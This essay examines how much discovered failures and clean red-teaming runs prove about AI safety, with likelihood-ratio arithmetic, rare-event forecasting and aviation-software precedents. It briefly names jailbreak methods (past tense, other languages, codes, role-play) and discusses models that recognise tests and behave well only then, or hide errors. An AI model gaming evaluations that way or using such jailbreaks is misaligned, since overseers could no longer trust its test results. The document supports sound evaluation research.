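# Discovered failures and unsuccessful red-teaming as evidence about AI safety

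## What one failure proves, what finding none proves, and for which claim

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The attackers, who may be people or programs, form a red team. They usually target a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and mostly work by writing prompts, reading the answers and trying again. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and often put filters around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. When a red team searches for some kind of failure and finds none, the outcome is called a null result.

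The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates its formal use to the US military in the 1960s, when a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security borrowed the term for mock break-ins, and AI developers then adopted it with a less precise meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves open who should attack, with what resources, and what should happen after they find a flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and reports that the field still has no consensus on the scope of red-teaming or how to assess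 it.

Developers publish red-teaming results when they release a model, and some of these results become evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that company safety frameworks commonly ask for a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk, often supported by red-teaming. Anyone who writes or reads such an argument needs to know how much a discovered failure proves and how much finding none proves.

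### Dijkstra's remark and its exceptions

Programmers faced this problem half a century earlier. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote, "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." The sentence also appears in his August 1969 working paper, *Structured programming*.

In the *Notes*, Dijkstra offered it as a corollary of an argument about hardware. His university in Eindhoven had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Testers could therefore try only a tiny fraction, and might miss whole classes of critical cases. The machine would also perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones,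 so its users needed all of them to be right.

Dijkstra's remark applies to a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, looking only at what goes in and what comes out, though people who quote it tend to omit this condition. His remedy was to study the mechanism's internal structure. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* explains that an engineer can use this structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. The engineer then has to test only those few cases, because reasoning covers the vast majority.

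In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne, who writes about software verification, lists three situations in which tests do establish the absence of bugs. A function may have so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. Tests may cover every input that anyone cares about, such as all dates within 10,000 years of today, even if the function accepts others. Or someone may prove that the inputs fall into classes whose members all behave alike, then test one from each.

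These exceptions fit language models badly. A model's inputs are finite in principle, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are 10^100 different prompts only twenty tokens long. Even for a single prompt, one safe response does not show that the next will be safe, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites a flagged case from Anthropic's Claude 2 documentation in which only about half of the sampled responses went wrong. It is also hard to identify classes of equivalent inputs. Published attacks have defeated refusals by putting the request into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play, so a tester who sees the model refuse one wording cannot assume that it will refuse another.

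A developer can move closer to the exceptions by narrowing what the system can do. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) suggest that developers might closely restrict what a model can do, instead of listing what it must not do, and use red-teaming to help set the limits. An assistant that can only choose among 200 fixed replies leaves far less to test than one that can write anything. Engineers treat an aircraft wing in roughly the same way, claiming that it is strong within a temperature range rather than under all conditions. This approach doesn't help with a general-purpose chatbot, because its selling point is that users can ask it anything.

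A red team that finds one input on which a system fails has refuted the claim that the system never fails. A search that finds no failures, even over a billion inputs, proves only that the system did not fail on those inputs when the team tried them. Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on the same asymmetry, that one counterexample refutes a universal law but no number of agreeing observations proves it.

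However, an apparent failure proves something only if it really is a failure. Anyone can check a multiplication by hand, but deciding whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous takes judgement, and graders make mistakes. Wayne points out that proving a program correct only proves that it conforms to a specification. Similarly, a failure is a departure from some specification, and CSET notes that the field has no settled account of what it means to "break" a model. A reproduced failure of a kind defined beforehand is therefore much more secure proof than a single odd transcript.

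### A null result as evidence

Finding no failures is evidence that a system is acceptable whenever that result is more probable with an acceptable system than with an unacceptable one. It is not proof. Similarly, a doctor who finds no lump has not proved that the patient has no tumour, but the patient is right to feel somewhat relieved if that kind of examination usually finds tumours.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a null result it is the probability of finding nothing if the system is acceptable, divided by the probability of finding nothing if it is not. Two properties of the red-teaming procedure fix it. The detection rate, q1, is the probability that the procedure finds a failure in an unacceptable system. The background rate, q0, is the probability that it produces a failure in an acceptable one, which can happen because "acceptable" may allow for rare failures and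 because graders raise false alarms. Then

likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − q0) / (1 − q1),

and multiplying the prior odds that the system is acceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that a system is acceptable, and a red team with a detection rate of 80% and a background rate of 10% finds no failures. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, so the odds that the system is acceptable rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. A weaker team with the same background rate, which would catch only 15% of unacceptable systems, could also truthfully report that it found no failures, but its null result has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, and moves the reviewer only from 50% to 51%.

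The reviewer's starting odds also matter. A reviewer who began with odds of 1 to 9 that the system was acceptable would still think it more likely unacceptable after the strong team's null result (odds of 1 to 2). If the strong team had found a failure, the ratio would have been 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 in favour of "unacceptable", and the undecided reviewer's probability that the system was acceptable would have fallen to about 11%. In this example a failure weighs more than a null result, but Kaur calculates that a clean run outweighs a single failure where failures are common enough.

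Dijkstra's asymmetry is the extreme case of this arithmetic. Suppose "acceptable" means that no failing input exists. An acceptable system then cannot produce a genuine failure, so q0 is zero apart from grading mistakes, and a confirmed failure has an infinite likelihood ratio against the system, which amounts to proof. A null result has the ratio 1 / (1 − q1), which becomes infinite only when q1 equals 1, meaning the search could not have missed a failure, as when testers try every input. Kaur makes a related point about capability. If the question is whether a model could produce a given output under any procedure, a null result has a ratio close to 1 however many prompts the testers ran, because a model that produces the output very rarely would probably pass the same tests.

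*Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018), argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test probably would have found any flaws in it. The test must therefore have a high detection rate. Mayo separates this requirement from the question of how probable the claim is, since a probable claim can still be "terribly tested" by the data at hand. For example, a reviewer may have good reason to think a small, old model is harmless, but the developer cannot cite a weak red-teaming exercise as that reason. In an earlier essay, Mayo (2006) made the same objection to Popper's followers, who hold that it is reasonable to adopt the theory that best survives criticism. That theory may have faced only poor criticism, in which case its survival is little evidence for it.

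If a fishing net's mesh is too wide to hold small fish, for example, the net will come up without any whether or not the lake is full of them, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober counts fishing among the cases where the method of observing affects what one observes. He defines the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, but adds that other measures would require other definitions.

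Matthew Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* challenges the probabilistic account, describing it as the view that absence of evidence counts when one would highly expect to find evidence. Brewer objects that geologists of the deep past appeal to missing evidence although they seldom expect to find any, and argues that such appeals are warranted pragmatically, because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. The objection has less force against the likelihood ratio, which needs only a difference between two probabilities, though a small difference gives weak evidence. The practical advice still applies to red-teaming, where a null result should prompt researchers to check the auxiliary hypothesis that the search was adequate.

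### Five claims that a developer might make

The argument so far has relied on the word "acceptable", whose meaning depends on the claim being tested. A vague enough claim will survive any test. Popper's example was the "inferiority complex" in Alfred Adler's psychology, which he charged could accommodate whatever a patient did. Mayo's blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) uses the example to show how loose wording lets a hypothesis pass poor tests. The claim "Our model is safe" is vague in the same way. Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers write down, before a red team starts, which threat it will probe, what risk they would tolerate and what would count as success.

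Five more definite claims are in circulation, often behind the same general assurance:

| The claim | What one reproduced failure does to it | What a null result does for it |
|---|---|---|
| No failure exists | Refutes it | Never proves it, short of a search that could not miss; usually adds little |
| The failure rate in use is below x | Seldom refutes it alone, and in a long run of trials may even support it | Supports it if the trials resemble real use and are numerous enough for that x |
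| Breaking the system costs more than y | Refutes it if the attackers spent less than y in all; otherwise leaves it standing | Supports it up to the effort the red team really spent, for attackers of similar skill |
| The system is better than an earlier or rival one | Settles nothing until the same attackers have tried the other system | Supports it only if the same attack breaks the other system |
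| The model has no disposition to deceive or sabotage | Proves that it can behave so in that setting, and counts against the claim; the cause may lie elsewhere | Supports it weakly, since a deceptive model that recognises the test may pass as well |

Dijkstra had in mind the claim that no failure exists, which is hardly ever worth making about a general-purpose model. Readers hear that claim anyway. CSET observes that when someone announces that a team "will red-team this AI model for safety", the audience often takes it as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, although the exercise only attempts to measure how safe it is.

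One failure can count for or against a claim about the failure rate. Suppose a developer claims that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses and runs 10,000 trials that resemble real use. A system that failed exactly once in 1,000 uses would fail about ten times in those trials, so if the testers see only one failure, they have good reason to believe the claim. The weak point is the assumption that the trials resemble real use, because red teams look for trouble and ordinary users mostly do not. Kaur shows that, in principle, if failures occur only on inputs that are rare in the test and common in deployment, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. A failure rate from one exercise also can't be carried over to another, because it depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model.

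Attackers choose their inputs, so a system that fails on only one in a billion random prompts is still unsafe against them if a determined person can find that prompt in an afternoon. Developers therefore sometimes claim only that breaking the system takes more than a certain number of hours, dollars or computer operations. Such a claim can be true even if failures exist. If the claim is "more than a week of skilled work", a jailbreak that took a skilled team three weeks is consistent with it, but one that a novice finds in an hour refutes it. Finding no failures in two days of effort cannot support a claim that breaking the system takes two months.

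To claim that a new model resists attacks better than its predecessor, evaluators need results obtained in the same way for both. Kaur cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues concluding that published attack success rates seldom meet the conditions for a valid comparison. CSET suggests including an unguarded version of the model whenever the purpose of an exercise is to test the guardrails. If the attackers succeed against the unguarded version and fail against the guarded one, the null result is evidence that the guardrails help, but only against those attacks.

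The claim about dispositions concerns what the model tends to do across situations that nobody has staged. A red team that catches a model hiding an error has shown that the model can do this, but not yet why. The cause may be a stable tendency, a plain mistake, or a prompt that invited the model to play a villain. Finding no failure is even weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test produces the same clean transcript as one that always behaves well, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Running more trials may not help. An argument of Kaur's implies that if the model infers it is being tested and then adopts one policy for the whole test, all the trials together can carry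 no more information than that policy does.

### The disagreement over null results

CSET researchers, drawing on a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies, hold that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and that readers should treat the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". They add that current red-teaming of language models yields no quantifiable results about a model's risks. Bengio and colleagues write that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", because bugs often escape detection, especially when red teams have limited access or resources.

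*Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that even several rounds of finding failures and training them away cannot give dependable guarantees. Predicting a system's overall reliability from its test results requires an assumption about how its errors are distributed. According to the paper, that distribution will stay unknown because there are so many possible paths through the system. The paper acknowledges that filters trained on machine-written examples can make jailbreaking harder.

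Kaur argues the opposite, that clean results have a weight that anyone can calculate from the assumed failure rate, the number of trials and the standard of evidence. Kaur's model is medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators still accepted trials as evidence, but only in proportion to their power to detect harm, and they worked out how to calculate that proportion.

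Much of this disagreement disappears once the claims are distinguished. CSET and the *International AI Safety Report* deny that finding nothing guarantees safety or implies low risk, and Kaur claims neither. The reason they give is that poorly equipped red teams miss things, which in effect means that detection rates are often low. That is a reason to measure the detection rate, which Kaur complains that laboratories almost never report.

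Kaur and the sceptics still disagree about failure rates in use. Kaur's formulas need roughly independent trials and an assumption that links test inputs to real ones, and Kaur concedes that without this link a clean benchmark implies nothing about deployment. The sceptics doubt that anyone can justify such a link for a system this complicated. Kaur seems right that a failure-rate figure follows if the assumptions hold, in which case a null result is some evidence about deployment. But the sceptics seem right that most current practice does not justify those assumptions, and a developer who cannot defend them has no figure to offer. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

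In the debate over whether AI evaluation can become a science, researchers who build evaluations observed that people take "we ran all the tests and found nothing" as reassurance even when the testers explicitly say they shouldn't. They expected this tendency to be strongest where a model's release depends on not failing. One reply was that sound policy may not need claims like "the model will never do this", because a skilled team has a good chance of producing an alarming demonstration if a model is truly dangerous, and policy should instead ensure that somebody acts on it. That reply assumes a high detection rate. Feffer and colleagues were less trusting after reviewing six exercises on systems from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others. They found that crowdsourced testers, short of time, kept to the kinds of harm that were easy to provoke, so harder kinds may have gone untested.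 In their judgement, public talk of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to solve the problem, and using red-teaming to answer every safety concern came close to "security theater".

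## How many clean trials support how strong a claim

Before running a test, a developer can calculate how strong a claim a clean run would support, and enlarge the test if needed. The calculation starts from the number of trials, where a trial is whatever the testers count as one independent attempt. In a benchmark, which is a fixed list of test prompts, each prompt usually counts as one trial.

### The rule of three

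Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of prompts. It passes any single prompt with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent prompts in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n.

Safety researchers often use AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). A model that fails on one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure, but a model that fails on one in 1,000 has about a 59% chance (0.999^520). If a million people each sent the second model one such request, about 1,000 of them would get a harmful answer.

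Testers can also run the formula backwards, by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. It gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing the observed result. That bound is 0.57%, or one in 174, for 520 clean prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

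This shortcut is called the "rule of three". James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1983). In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, surgeons at the University of Cologne, urged doctors to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They stated it for samples of more than 30 patients.

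The bound means only that a model with a failure rate above 0.57% would have passed every trial less than 5% of the time. People often read it as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.57%, but that claim would need a prior belief about the rate, which the formula does not include. A rate of one in 1,000 is well below the bound, so a clean run that yields a respectable bound can still be unsurprising from a model that fails that often.

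The rule can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that this pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For example, suppose a developer runs 520 clean prompts in each of ten harm categories that are equally common in use. Averaging the ten bounds gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the overall failure rate, but pooling the prompts into one sample of 5,200 gives about 0.06%.

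### Kaur's two hypotheses

An upper bound does not tell a reviewer how far to change their mind. To calculate that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at an unacceptable rate, p_u. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials, in favour of "acceptable", is then

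[(1 − p_s) / (1 − p_u)]^n.

This is the earlier formula for a null result, applied to one prompt and raised to the nth power. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on AdvBench gives a ratio of 1.3, which moves a reviewer from even odds to 56% confidence in the lower rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 13.7 and the reviewer moves to 93%.

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor K:

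n = ln K / ln[(1 − p_s) / (1 − p_u)] ≈ ln K / (p_u − p_s).

| Unacceptable rate (acceptable rate is half of it) | Clean trials for a factor of 2 | For a factor of 10 | For a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The required factor depends on the reviewer's starting odds and on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. AdvBench has too few prompts to reach that factor, even for a failure rate of 1%.

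Showing that one model fails half as often as another takes even more prompts, because both failure rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With only the prompts in AdvBench, they would detect it about 23% of the time.

Kaur's two theorems follow from putting a ceiling on n. If testers can afford at most N trials, the lowest unacceptable rate at which a clean run can still deliver the factor K is approximately

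p_min ≈ ln K / [N(1 − r)],

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With 100,000 trials, a factor of 2 and r = 0.5, this comes to about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. Above that rate, some affordable number of clean trials is enough. Below it, none is, however varied the prompts. Kaur does not assert that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons falls below the line. The claim is conditional: if it does, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks there and rely on other kinds of evidence.

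The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption about testing budgets, which grow over time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models, or more than three million answers per model. Repeated answers to 313 requests are not three million independent trials, for reasons given below. Even so, a budget 100 times larger lowers the line only by a factor of 100.

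A test that better separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones may take less work than a longer test. Suppose a skilled attacker's campaign, a series of attempts each informed by the last, would break 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then favor the model being acceptable by a likelihood ratio of 9. If the unacceptable failure rate is 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

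### When a clean run outweighs a failure

Suppose instead that exactly one of the n prompts produces a failure. The likelihood ratio in favour of "unacceptable" is

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

The failure itself doubles the odds against the model, if the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The other n − 1 prompts were clean, however, and they pull the odds back. For AdvBench's 520 prompts the two results compare as follows:

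| Unacceptable rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.03 for "acceptable" | 1.95 for "unacceptable" |
| 0.1% | 1.30 for "acceptable" | 1.54 for "unacceptable" |
| 0.2% | 1.68 for "acceptable" | 1.19 for "unacceptable" |
| 0.5% | 3.69 for "acceptable" | 1.84 for "acceptable" |
| 1% | 13.7 for "acceptable" | 6.8 for "acceptable" |

The two kinds of evidence are equally strong at a rate of about 0.13%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts in the benchmark, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

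The bottom rows largely explain why a clean run can be stronger evidence than a failure, which Kaur presents as a surprise. At an unacceptable rate of 1%, a bad model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and a good one between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, so it is evidence for the good model. Kaur's statement that a clean run at 1% carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure (measured on a logarithmic scale) therefore compares two results that both favour the good model. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean run the stronger, only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

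This is consistent with Dijkstra's remark, which was about the claim that no bug exists. That claim sets the acceptable failure rate at zero, so there is no crossing rate. Kaur's acceptable model can fail occasionally.

### Choosing the rates and the prompts

The unacceptable rate is the failure rate that would rule out release, and the reviewer chooses it rather than measuring it. Kaur's wording sometimes suggests that each category of harm has its own rate, as when a laboratory tests "a category with a one percent base rate". A developer could exploit this after a clean run on AdvBench by choosing 1% as the unacceptable rate and reporting a likelihood ratio of 13.7, when a rate of 0.01% would have given 1.03. The developer therefore has to set the rate before the test and justify it by the harm that failures would cause.

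The number of clean prompts needed also depends on the gap between the two rates. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, doubling the odds that the true rate is the acceptable one takes about 770 clean prompts when the acceptable rate is 0.01%, and about 6,900 when it is 0.09%.

A real model can also have any failure rate, not just one of two. A fuller analysis would spread the reviewer's prior belief over every possible rate, but statisticians disagree about how to do this for someone who knows nothing in advance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting recommendations after a run with no events, and that a 95% bound adopted out of caution may backfire in later decisions. It recommends building existing knowledge into the prior. For a new model, that might include its predecessor's failure rate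 on the same prompts.

The calculation also applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur tried to measure this by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another and under 0.06 for similarity to the real questions. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. It does not show how closely they resemble requests from people who mean harm. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

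### Similar prompts count for less

AdvBench's 520 prompts are not independent trials, although the formulas so far treat them as if they were. Its creators wrote 50 harmful behaviours by hand, then had a language model generate more, ten at a time, from five examples drawn at random. The resulting list contains many near-copies. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), 24 of the 520 instructions contain the word "bomb", and two of those differ only in whether they tell the model to "write" or "create" the same tutorial. If a model has refused one of those two, its refusal of the other adds little evidence.

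Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. A ρ of 0 means that the prompts behave independently, and a ρ of 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If AdvBench consisted of families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1, its 520 prompts would be worth about 274. With families of 25 they would be worth about 153, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. In the extreme case, families of ten whose members always agree would leave 52 trials.

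Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three gives only a rough answer, and says it is better to model the families directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) supports this. It compared several ways of computing error margins for small tests with clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters produced margins that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

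In some benchmarks, the correlation is very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averaged about 0.9, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130 questions. These figures describe wrong answers about machinery and shouldn't be applied to safety tests, but they show that a large set of related questions can provide only as much evidence as a much smaller set of independent ones.

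Testers also have to measure the correlation among failures themselves, which can differ from the correlation among scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) scored a model on 11,873 reading questions drawn from 1,204 paragraphs. Scores on questions about the same paragraph showed almost no correlation (−0.003). When the analysis recorded only whether each score was in the top tenth, much as a safety test records only whether an answer is bad enough to count as a failure, the correlation was 0.064. A developer who finds no clustering in average harmfulness scores and declares the trials independent could therefore be wrong about the failures.

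A clean run has no failures, so testers can't use it to estimate how correlated failures are. They have to take an estimate from a weaker model that failed on the same prompts, or assume a pessimistic one.

Testers can also go wrong by counting trials in one unit and stating the failure rate in another. In its 2023 documentation for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. From this, Kaur calculates a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it. Counting an expert's hundred connected probes as a hundred trials would be a similar mistake, because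 together they make up one campaign and therefore one trial.

### The precedent in aircraft software

Engineers who write aircraft software reached the limits of testing decades ago. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

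*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) calculates how long it would take to verify a life-critical reliability requirement by testing. It starts from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the probability of at least one failure in n inputs when each fails with probability p. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight will fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

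Butler and Finelli also asked whether a record of finding and fixing bugs could provide a shortcut. They used data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

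The one exception is a system that receives inputs rarely in service but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.32 years instead of 1.14 million. This partly applies to language models, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and get through years of conversations in a day. But the developer still needs as many varied prompts as the failure rate requires and has to grade every answer. Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

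Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the odds are only even that it will last as long again. Applied to prompts, the same reasoning gives a model with 520 clean trials even odds of passing the next 520, and about a 0.05% chance of passing the next million. An observer who starts with more confidence can end with more, but most of it then comes from what the observer believed before the test. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must practically believe in the million hours already. Littlewood and Strigini accept that others may model ignorance differently, but argue that this cannot make up a difference of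 several orders of magnitude.

Kaur advises relying on other evidence where benchmarks are insufficient. Littlewood and Strigini examined several other kinds of evidence for software and found them weak too. By their formula, a development method that had succeeded on all eight of its previous projects would still have a 10% chance of failing on the next, which is far from one in a billion. Combining a good track record with a long clean test helped, but not dramatically. Their view reached engineering standards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

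### Forecasting from near misses

All the calculations above count each trial as a pass or a fail. But a model's answers to the same prompt can vary randomly, so of two prompts that both drew refusals, one might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a trillion. Researchers who measure these probabilities have more information than Kaur's theorems assume.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to draw out an unwanted behaviour. They call this chance, for any given prompt, its elicitation probability, p. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that at the top of the range, the logarithm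 of the fraction of prompts above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten prompts and extend it to scores higher than any in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−3 chance. The exponent halves when the prompts become ten times rarer. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that this halving continues, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach 10^−1.5, about 3%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−0.75, about 18%. So even if a test of 1,000 prompts drew no harmful answers, we could use its results to forecast a serious failure at 100,000 prompts.

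To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, it was within that range 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

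Most of these results don't measure real harm directly, but use an easier substitute, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous fact. A smaller trial used answers actually sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which no test prompt had reached a 50% elicitation probability but some later prompt did.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Predicting behavior over a billion prompts from 1,000 test prompts requires extrapolating by a factor of a million, where they expect the same trend to hold but have not tested it.

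*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied this forecasting method to real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to about 2,000 others gave a probability about 60 times too small.

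They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation among the top few scores tends to push the forecast up, which fits the earlier finding that it was more often too high than too low. The true tail may curve instead of following a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The deployment may also contain a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked. The line then describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. The missing kind of prompt seems the most serious problem for a safety claim, because nothing in the test data would reveal it.

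Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the large number of samples needed to measure very small probabilities. They adjust a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge, and they tested it only on fairly small models answering single questions.

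Their brute-force samples show that testing each prompt once can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of the 313 requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording also changed the chance of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully was less than one in a million, but it rose to 19% when the question was worded slightly differently.

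Angell and colleagues report that their estimates on 30% of a set of reworded requests accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But they split the set at random, and it contained 25 versions of each request, so nearly every prompt in the 70% had other versions of the same request in the 30%. That makes the task easier than forecasting prompts of a new kind. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules for grading such forecasts when the probabilities are between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where finding the true value by plain sampling would require too many samples.

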